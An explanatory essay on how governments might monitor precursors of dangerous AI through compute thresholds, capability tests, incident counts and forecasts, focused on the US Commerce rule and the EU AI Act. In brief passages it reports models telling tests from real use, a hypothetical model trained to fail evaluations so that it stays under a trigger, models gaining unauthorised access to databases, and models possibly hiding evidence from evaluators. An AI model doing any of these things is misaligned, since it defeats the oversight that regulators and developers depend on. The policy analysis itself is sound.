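# Monitoring the precursors of dangerous AI without forecasting catastrophe

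## What it means to monitor precursors

A government that wants to prevent a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) can ask the companies that build it to estimate the risk or to report what they are doing and planning. Companies that follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI work out how a model could do large-scale harm and then estimate the probability and severity of each risk, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. A rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed in September 2024 would have required companies to email the department every quarter about any training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including runs planned for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). An engineer could supply that information from the company's own records and plans, without forecasting harm.

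A precursor is an observable input, capability or event, such as a very large training run, that tends to come before a serious harm. The harm itself, such as mass casualties or the loss of human control over AI, is the endpoint. Experts disagree widely about how probable any such endpoint is, and much of the appeal of monitoring precursors is that people can do it without estimating that probability.

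The American rule never took effect. The Biden administration left office without finalizing it, and President Trump repealed the executive order behind it on his first day in office in January 2025, which paused the proposal, as Robusto explains in *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?* The requirement that companies submit safety-test results to the government ended at the same time, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The draft is still a useful example because it is short and specifies exactly what companies would have had to count.

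### Training, compute and tests

A company makes an AI model by training it. The model starts as a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which software changes repeatedly as the model works through examples, until its outputs improve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, reports that the most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Inference is the running of the finished model each time somebody uses it, for instance to plan a trip.

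Training and inference both use compute, a word that covers both the chips and the amount of calculation they do. The usual unit of calculation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The Commerce rule counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It also covered any cluster of closely linked machines able to do more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so they take longer.

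Compute measures the effort that goes into a model, but a regulator may care more about what the model can do. A capability evaluation tests this, often in a field where skill is dangerous, such as finding flaws in software or working with pathogens. Companies run many of these tests before deploying a model, which means putting it to use either externally, with customers, or internally, with only their own staff. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers and the public know especially little about internal deployment.

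### The five parts of a regime

Designers of a scheme for monitoring precursors must decide what to measure, who reports it, who verifies the report, what value triggers a response, and what the response is. The indicator is the measurement, together with its unit, source and reporting interval. The trigger is the value that sets off a response fixed in advance.

Suppose a parliament is worried about AI models that can break into computer networks, and passes a law based on a set of 100 hacking exercises. The indicator is the number of exercises a model solves without help. Each company reports its best model's score every quarter, and a state laboratory verifies the report by rerunning 20 exercises picked at random. The trigger is a score of 60. A company whose model reaches it must restrict the model to vetted customers within 30 days and keep the restriction in place until the laboratory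 approves the company's safeguards.

One company reports 41 in the spring and 55 in the summer. In the autumn it reports 58, although the true score is 63. The laboratory reruns its 20 exercises and the model solves 13. The inspectors would expect 11 or 12 if the true score were 58, but a result from so few exercises can easily vary by two in either direction, so they accept the report and take no action. If they had rerun all 100 exercises, they would have caught the false report. The company understated the score because a restriction depended on it, and it could have got the same result without lying by training the model to fail a few exercises. This is a Goodhart effect, in which a measure tends to lose its meaning once rewards or penalties depend on it.

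Nobody in this example estimates the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack, but whoever chose 60 rather than 50 or 80 probably had some view of what malicious people might do with a model at that level.

The Commerce rule clearly specified four of the five parts. The indicator was operations per training run, the company reported it, and the trigger was 10²⁶. The response was a list of questions, with answers due in 30 days, that would have covered the security of the training process, the ownership and protection of the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The fifth part, verification, was weak. Officials could send back an incomplete filing and demand a new one within 14 days, but the rule gave them no way to count operations themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds the same gap in existing compute rules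 more broadly, none of which has an independent technical means of confirming that a reported figure is accurate or that a company disclosed every run it should have.

### Kinds of precursor

Precursors differ in how early they appear and in how much they reveal about the harm.

| Kind | Example of an indicator | When it appears | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Operations in a training run | Before the model exists | Loose |
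| Capabilities | Hacking exercises solved | After training, often before release | Closer, if the test is good |
| Uses | Share of a company's research that AI carries out | After internal or external deployment | Close |
| Incidents | Break-ins by AI agents | After something has gone wrong | Direct |

A leading indicator moves before the thing it warns of, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Inputs move earliest. When the Commerce Department wrote its rule, its training threshold was above all or virtually all models in use, and the department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

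Training compute can be measured early, but it is only weakly connected to danger, and the connection has been getting weaker. As Bengio and colleagues report, improvements increasingly come from refining a model after its first round of training, and from using more compute at inference so that it can work through a problem in steps. Commerce defined training broadly enough to include the refinement, but a count of training operations still leaves out inference. Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. A developer could therefore acquire a dangerous capability with little increase in measured training compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accordingly treats compute as a first filter for finding models that may need a closer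 look, and capabilities as the better trigger for extra safeguards.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in capability tests, meaning that scores from before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. A score can be too high or too low, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. Sometimes the model has seen the test questions during training, which inflates its score, and sometimes the test covers only a narrow set of tasks. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous capability can go undetected.

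Observing how people use a model removes some of this guesswork. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, which is stronger evidence of cyber risk than a test score. But those best placed to report a use, such as criminals or companies guarding trade secrets, often have the most reason to keep quiet.

Incidents need the least interpretation but arrive last. Whether an incident is a leading or lagging indicator depends on the harm in question. A break-in is a lagging indicator of the damage it causes, but it may be a leading indicator of a much larger attack by the same method. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, cites models that have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. It predicts that such incidents will become more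 frequent and more consequential. Counting them carefully gives a government warning only if the early ones are small.

### The evidence dilemma

Choosing among these kinds partly means choosing when to act. Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to gather and assess. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. It is most acute for risks at the frontier of AI, where scientific understanding is weakest.

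Monitoring precursors eases the dilemma when the early response takes little work. Commerce estimated that its survey would take all the new respondents together 5,000 hours a year, a small effort to waste if the worry proved unfounded. The answers would also have helped officials judge whether anything stronger was needed. Ziosi describes California's frontier AI law in similar terms, as an attempt to generate evidence for later policy. But gathering evidence does not by itself prevent anything, and a regime that responds only by asking more questions postpones the hard decision, perhaps until it is too late to matter. An early choice of indicator can also become entrenched even if it is a bad one. Commerce expected to update its thresholds as the technology advanced, but it would be harder to admit that operations were the wrong thing to count.

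### Choosing what to watch

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a method for deciding which precursors deserve attention. They saw flaws in the two existing approaches. Surveys asked experts when some distant capability would arrive, but the questions were often ambiguous, the respondents often had no training in forecasting, and the answers could not show why they disagreed. Projects that measured AI progress tracked many indicators with little systematic thought about which ones mattered most.

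The method starts from one event that somebody wants warning of. The organisers collect milestones on the way to it by expert elicitation, which means gathering specialists' judgements through interviews, surveys or workshops. Cremer and Whittlestone would ask machine-learning researchers about the limitations of the methods they use every day, because researchers know these well but have no special knowledge of the path to human-level AI. Each limitation becomes a milestone, which researchers reach when they overcome it.

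Next the experts draw a causal graph, a diagram of the milestones connected by arrows. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A will allow further progress on B. The experts can draw separate graphs and merge them after discussion, or build one together and vote where they cannot agree. Finally they identify the canaries, which are milestones with many outgoing arrows, since progress on these allows progress on many others, and bottlenecks, which lie on the only path to something important.

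The first of the paper's two illustrations concerns voter manipulation. Organisers would interview people who run online influence campaigns and ask what holds them back. They might say that voters stop chatting once they notice they are talking to a bot. A workshop of language-technology experts, developmental linguists and evolutionary biologists would then map the steps towards a more convincing bot, and might choose sentiment analysis, the automatic reading of emotional tone, as a canary. The example is hypothetical, and Cremer and Whittlestone did not hold the interviews or the workshop.

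The second illustration has some data behind it. The endpoint is "high-level machine intelligence", which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer had already interviewed 25 experts in fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience about what kept current methods from reaching it. The two authors drew the graph from those interviews by themselves, and call it far from definitive. It yielded three candidate canaries:

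- representations that break an input into separate, abstract parts which a model can recombine;
- flexible memory, which lets a model store knowledge, reuse it and revise it;
- the ability to posit things that are not visible in a scene, such as another person's intentions.

These canaries would be difficult to write into a regulation, because none comes with a unit of measurement or a pass mark. According to the paper, the first underpins mathematical reasoning, among other abilities. Bengio and colleagues record that AI systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. Someone watching for the first canary in the years between the paper and that result would have struggled to say on what date AI achieved it.

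Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge other weaknesses. A canary might give almost no warning if progress on the later milestones followed immediately. A good map of the obstacles to powerful AI could also serve as a research plan and speed up the development it was meant to warn of. They would rather have some false alarms than miss a real one, so they favour a low bar for calling a milestone a canary. Somebody then has to watch each canary. Elicitation also takes a lot of time and resources, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of a specialist workshop, adds that few experts know both AI development and the fields in which it might do harm. Some participants wanted to test language models as substitutes for the experts, but others doubted such a new and unproven approach.

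An arrow on a causal graph is a prediction about how research will unfold, even without a date or a probability attached. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that the only way to find out how accurate such maps are is to run trials and check the predictions against later progress.

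## The dispute over catastrophe probabilities

Cremer and Whittlestone's maps connect milestones to a distant event without requiring an estimate of its probability. Many people have estimated it, and their answers differ enormously. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET brief by Lohn (2026), cites a study in which a group worried about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad, at 0.25, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. In another study, superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting world events, gave a median probability of 0.0038 for extinction from AI by 2100. A government would probably pass very different laws depending on whether it believed the worried group or the sceptics.

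### The case against using the numbers

In July 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on any of these estimates. They do not object to forecasting as research, or to companies using it privately. But they think a state owes people a reason when it restricts what they may do, and that an unsupported number does not provide one. If a government banned the open release of AI models, for example, the companies and users who lost out could fairly ask where the number came from.

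A forecaster might base a probability on similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and their choice of drivers may change the estimate by perhaps 20 percent. Political events are harder to match, but even unusual ones usually have similar precedents. When forecasters were asking whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but many negotiations had failed and many states had withdrawn from agreements. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

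A theory can sometimes make up for a missing historical record. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, because physics connects an asteroid's size to its energy. AI has no equivalent theory. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than any in the asteroid calculation, and this approach doesn't address whether people could control such an AI.

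That leaves forecasters to rely on personal judgement. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts, who spent months trying to change one another's minds, mostly without success. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, while the same range for superforecasters was roughly zero to 1 percent.

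Narayanan and Kapoor think that a good track record, which often leads people to trust a forecaster's unexplained judgements, doesn't justify trusting those judgements about rare events. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G both know the true probability of everything they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. F is the better forecaster, but it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that F would have the higher logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

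The numbers are large because F and G disagree on only one forecast in 100, and then only slightly, while luck on the other 99 moves both scores a lot. If G's floor is ε, the average gap between their scores is of order ε² on the logarithmic score and ε³ on the Brier score. The effect of luck on an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the number of forecasts needed grows as 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶. With ε at 0.01, these are 10⁸ and 10¹². The example is somewhat unfair because F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough on the logarithmic score, which is still far more than the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament.

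People can also score well by ignoring a danger. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, imagines a world with a 2 percent chance each year of a large catastrophe, which would take 50 years on average to happen. Until it does, people who say "about zero" have better records than people who say 2 percent. When it happens, anyone who said exactly zero gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Narayanan and Kapoor think this penalty leads careful forecasters to round up, and they suspect that published estimates of AI risk are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are also more likely to go into AI research.

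They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject those that make sense only if the risk is urgent, especially restrictions on AI development. They do accept forecasts of milestones, such as scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), because milestones come often enough for a forecaster to build a track record.

### What defenders of forecasting reply

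Defenders of numerical estimates reply that a policy without a number still depends on a forecast, only a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, without saying by how much. Readers interpret words such as "unlikely" very differently, whereas two people who give numbers can at least see how far apart they are. But numbers do not always help. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she bewildered experts by counting herself an optimist because her estimate of doom was only 15 percent.

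Forecasters have also done well on events with no obvious reference class. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 45 percent in late January. It reached 70 percent on 11 February, two days after one news outlet published an article predicting that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. However, that question resolved within three months, and forecasters could compare it with earlier invasions. A question about extinction by 2100 could take decades to resolve, and there are no earlier cases to compare it with.

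Forecasts of earlier events may be more useful for monitoring precursors than forecasts of catastrophe itself. Suppose one person puts the probability of extinction at one in a million and another puts it at 10 percent. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, but the attack would surprise the first person, who gives it a 1 percent chance, much more than the second, who gives it 80 percent. The probability of extinction given the attack cannot exceed the original probability of extinction divided by the probability of the attack. If the attack happened, the first person's estimate could therefore rise up to a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, while the second person's could rise only to 12.5 percent.

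In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues built a method on this idea. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views of AI risk. They then scored each question by how much participants judged its answer would reveal about whether AI will cause extinction by 2100. A regulator could use such a list to choose indicators and explain the choice. But the scores come from the experts' own probabilities, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts apply here too.

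### Belief, plausibility and probability

Lohn suspects that some of the disagreement comes from asking for a single number. A probability expresses randomness well, but most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance. Lohn uses a die to illustrate the difference.

Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three. You know of only one star, so the evidence supports a confidence of 1/6 that a roll will show a star. Lohn calls this Belief, the strength of the evidence in favour. Only two sides definitely have no star, so up to four could have one, which gives 4/6. This is Plausibility, or what remains after you subtract the evidence against. If somebody insists on a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. All three answers are reasonable, and they differ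 by up to a factor of four.

An expert can express the same distinctions with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The probability is C/(C+N), which leaves ignorance out of the calculation completely. Two groups could therefore have exactly the same evidence for a catastrophe and still report probabilities that differ by a factor of 250, as in Lohn's illustration:

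| Group | For (Belief) | Against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Worried | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

Nobody asked the participants for these numbers. If the numbers were accurate, the two groups would disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much they do not know, but the participants' explanations suggest that they also disagreed about the case for catastrophe. The worried group was impressed by the precedent of more intelligent species driving others extinct. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to happen slowly.

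Lohn would have policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would show whether a low estimate reflects evidence against the event or just a lack of information, which monitoring can help address.

The method can produce very different results from the same levels of confidence. If two experts are 15 percent and 20 percent confident in a catastrophe, and the rest of each estimate is ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, the combined Belief is 0.03 or 0.042, depending on the formula. Lohn admits that this variety is an important shortcoming, and that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. Plausibility is close to 1 for almost anything that nobody has studied, so a politician could present total ignorance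 about a danger as near-certainty that it is real.

### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Unlike forecasts of extinction, many forecasts of AI progress can now be checked. By 2025, 38 questions from the 2022 tournament had answers, and the organisers scored the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent.

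Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that assumed current trends would continue. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who had to trust somebody's estimates should trust the forecasting experts' over the AI experts'. These results give little support for that preference, at least on AI.

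The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views of existential risk. The most accurate forecasters were neither the most nor the least worried. This is a problem for defenders who hope to use short-run accuracy to learn whom to trust about catastrophe.

Forecasters continued to underestimate the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to have a time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, meaning that it would succeed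 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a skilled person three hours. AI reached it in April. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them.

Even people who expected fast progress have had to revise their forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used an outside evaluator's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress to calculate that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had assigned a less than 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. The outside estimate was rough, but it changed their forecasts substantially.

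The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in a 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks, but underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output so far. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that people with good records on AI capabilities have done much worse at forecasting politics and culture, which increasingly determine what happens with AI.

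These misses may not carry over fully to forecasts of catastrophe. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but whether a disaster follows also depends on safeguards, attackers and what governments do, and forecasters have a poor record of predicting government action. A regulator can be more confident of a narrower lesson, that an indicator forecasters expect to reach its trigger in three years may reach it in one. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) rates trends in compute and investment as robust signals of direction and predictions of specific dates as weak signals.

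### Forecasts that have to earn trust

The economist Abaluck (2026) takes a position between the two camps in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*. Under this proposal, forecasts of catastrophe could trigger regulation, but only after the forecasters had proved accurate on more frequent events.

A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems from advanced AI models. The systems would have read-only access to every leading AI company's code, training runs and research notes. Each would estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if a company carried on as planned. If the combined estimate passed a threshold, the company would have to pause frontier development while people audited its safety. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a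 fixed period.

Abaluck wants this because many current schemes tie safeguards to capabilities a model has already shown. Those capabilities may be a poor guide to danger, or they may appear only after the dangerous change has happened.

The questions would have to be as precise as a betting contract. In Abaluck's example, OpenAI releases a hypothetical GPT-7 to general customers before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The evaluators estimate the probability that a biological incident kills at least a million people worldwide by June 2029 and that access to GPT-7 contributed substantially to it.

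Before anyone relied on such an estimate, the evaluators would answer easier questions, such as when a company will release its next main model, how that model will score on a given benchmark, how much one AI model can speed up the training of another, and how many biosecurity failures short of a disaster will occur. If the evaluators could not beat superforecasters and prediction markets on these questions despite their inside information, a regulator would have little reason to trust their estimate of the risk of a million deaths.

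Abaluck wrote in June 2026 that the best human forecasters were still ahead of AI. That gap has nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on its benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The humans did better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

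But the proposal depends on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first, and these are harder. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier, and that specialists still rank it below the top superforecasters on them. Forecasts of AI progress are also weak. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

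A conditional forecast may also fail to show what a rule would achieve. Suppose companies skip safeguards only on models they have found harmless. The forecast probability of disaster given no safeguards would then be low, and a regulator might wrongly conclude that safeguards do nothing. Abaluck accepts that forecasts of what a rule would change are more useful in principle, and expects them to depend heavily on the rule's details.

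Successful regulation would make the forecasts harder to check. If a high reading leads to a pause and the company never releases the model, nobody finds out whether the release would have caused a disaster. The evaluators' track records would rest mainly on low readings and minor events, and the tournament results give little reason to think that skill at judging these carries over to catastrophe. A company or its models might also hide evidence from the evaluators. Abaluck proposes audits, severe penalties, and a varied set of evaluators whose identities the companies would not know, but doubts that anyone can fully prevent models from hiding evidence.

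He also gives no threshold for action in the less extreme cases that a regulator is more likely to face, though he thinks a 10 percent chance of extinction within a year would clearly demand an immediate response.

### Does choosing an indicator require a forecast?

Even somebody who tracks indicators because they distrust all of these forecasts is relying on a forecast, whether or not they write it down. People monitor AI's hacking skills rather than its ability to write poetry because they think a model with those skills is more likely to contribute to serious harm.

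The objection is right, but a regime may need only a very weak forecast. How strong it has to be depends on the cost of the response. Suppose a harm would cost H and a response costs C. The response pays for itself if it cuts the probability of the harm by at least C/H. The figures below are invented, for a harm of $100 billion:

| Response | Cost | Smallest cut in probability that pays |
|---|---|---|
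| Safety test | $1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Delayed release | $100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pause in development | $1 billion | 1 in 100 |

A response cannot remove more risk than there is, so anyone who supports the pause on these grounds must think the harm has at least a 1 percent chance of happening without it. Suppose two groups as far apart as Lohn's put the probability of this invented harm at 0.1 percent and 25 percent. The sceptics would reject the pause even if it were certain to work. They could still support the test, which would be worthwhile if it removed one hundredth of the risk they see. For the worried group, the test would have to remove only one part in 25,000 of the risk they see.

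However, a test reduces risk only if someone acts on the result, and that action may be the expensive pause. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the test flags one model in 100, including 80 percent of those that would go on to cause the harm. A sceptic who starts at 0.001 should then give a flagged model a probability of 0.08 (0.001 × 0.8 ÷ 0.01). If a pause halves that probability, the reduction of 0.04 is enough to justify the pause's cost. Testing every model and pausing the flagged ones would cost an average of $11 million per model and prevent $40 million of expected harm, whereas pausing every model without a test would cost $1 billion per model and prevent $50 million. The sceptic can therefore agree in advance to a pause after a bad result while still opposing one today.

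The calculation still depends on a forecast, because it assumes that the test will catch 80 percent of the dangerous models. If the test caught only 1 percent of them, it would be no better than picking models at random, and the same $11 million would prevent half a million dollars of harm. But people can gather evidence about how good a test is by checking whether models that score highly on hacking exercises also turn up more often in real break-ins, most of which are far smaller than a catastrophe. They would still have to assume that a test that predicts small break-ins also predicts large ones.

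The method works only for harms of limited size. Some people regard extinction as an almost unlimited loss, because it would also prevent every future life. With H that large, C/H is practically zero, and the method would justify any response, however far-fetched the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. The cost of a response is also hard to estimate. A test that costs a company $1 million could cost society more. Sarma and colleagues mention that rules can favour large companies over start-ups and prevent some research from starting.

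Even so, cheap measures make sense on either side's assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Sarma and colleagues recommend technical expertise in government and the capacity to evaluate AI systems, whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. The RAND researchers are more cautious about automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and none of them alone changed policy dramatically. They would rather a reading prompted officials to reconsider their plans than committed them to a specific response. Officials could then design the regime with less forecasting, but they would have to make a forecast when the reading arrived, possibly with very little time.

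## The European Union's training-compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act sets out in advance what a developer must do when a model crosses a training-compute threshold. If training a general-purpose AI model takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. These duties apply without anyone first estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls this the most concrete threshold regime at present.

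### What the Act presumes

A general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, can competently do many different kinds of task. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines gives a rough test, which a model meets if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Every company that puts such a model on the EU market must produce certain documents, including a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

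Systemic risk is a narrower category. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the definition, which covers risks from "high-impact capabilities" whose effects could spread widely through products that other companies build on a model. The harms include damage to public health, security and fundamental rights. When enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also listed chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

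According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure this directly, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider or the Commission can argue that the threshold gives the wrong answer for a particular model.

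### Counting the operations

Engineers can estimate training compute before they switch on a single chip, with a rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

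Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations, which is 20 percent over the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 9 × 10²⁴, just under. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, the estimate should count only the parameters in use.

A second method starts from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed does about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Training the larger model in the example would take about 63,000 chip-weeks at that speed. If the chips averaged 40 percent of their rated speed, the company would need about 16,000 of them for ten weeks.

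*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research service, suggests verifying a company's declaration by checking whether its figures from the two methods agree. A company that declared 9 × 10²⁴ operations based on parameters and tokens, but had kept 16,000 A100s busy for ten weeks, would need to explain the discrepancy. This check can't detect a run that a company never declared, so the study also discusses protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters of chips.

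The Act counts cumulative compute, which includes more than pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, also includes fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by an AI model). Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually adds around 1 percent to pre-training compute, and up to about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. For the 15-trillion-token model, an extra 1 percent would bring the total to 9.09 × 10²⁴, while an extra 14 percent would bring it to 1.026 × 10²⁵ and the company would have to notify.

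Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for leaving fine-tuning out of the count, because the research connecting compute to performance concerns pre-training and developers fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time is impractical. The Act's broader count has proved the better choice. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that training after pre-training has become much more important and resource-intensive since late 2024. A count of pre-training alone would therefore now miss a growing share of training.

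A broad count is harder to do, however. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that companies must include all compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, so developers have to decide which compute contributes directly. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all such compute unless a specific exclusion applies, but they had to propose separate treatment for models distilled from other models or made by merging several. They also acknowledge that much of their guidance rests on limited data and informal talks with AI companies' employees, because most of the companies have not published how they divide their compute.

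### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of when "it becomes known" that the model will cross it. Suppose the company in the example settles on its design in January, reserves the chips in March and finishes training in June. It cannot wait until June to notify the Commission, because it can calculate the training compute from the design in January. But its plans could still change after January. Erben and colleagues propose starting the two-week period when the company commits resources to pre-training, which would mean March. They also ask for a clearer statement of how certain a company has to be that its model will cross the threshold.

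When it notifies the Commission, the company may argue that its model is an exception, for instance because the model falls well short of the most advanced ones despite the large amount of compute used to train it. The burden of proof is on the company. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the company of its decision. If not, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so filing a weak rebuttal does not delay them.

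The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It must consider a list of criteria. The first three in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and the amount of training compute. In the same series as Erben and colleagues' study, other experts examined capability tests and a model's reach as further grounds for designation. A company can ask the Commission to reassess a designated model after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons.

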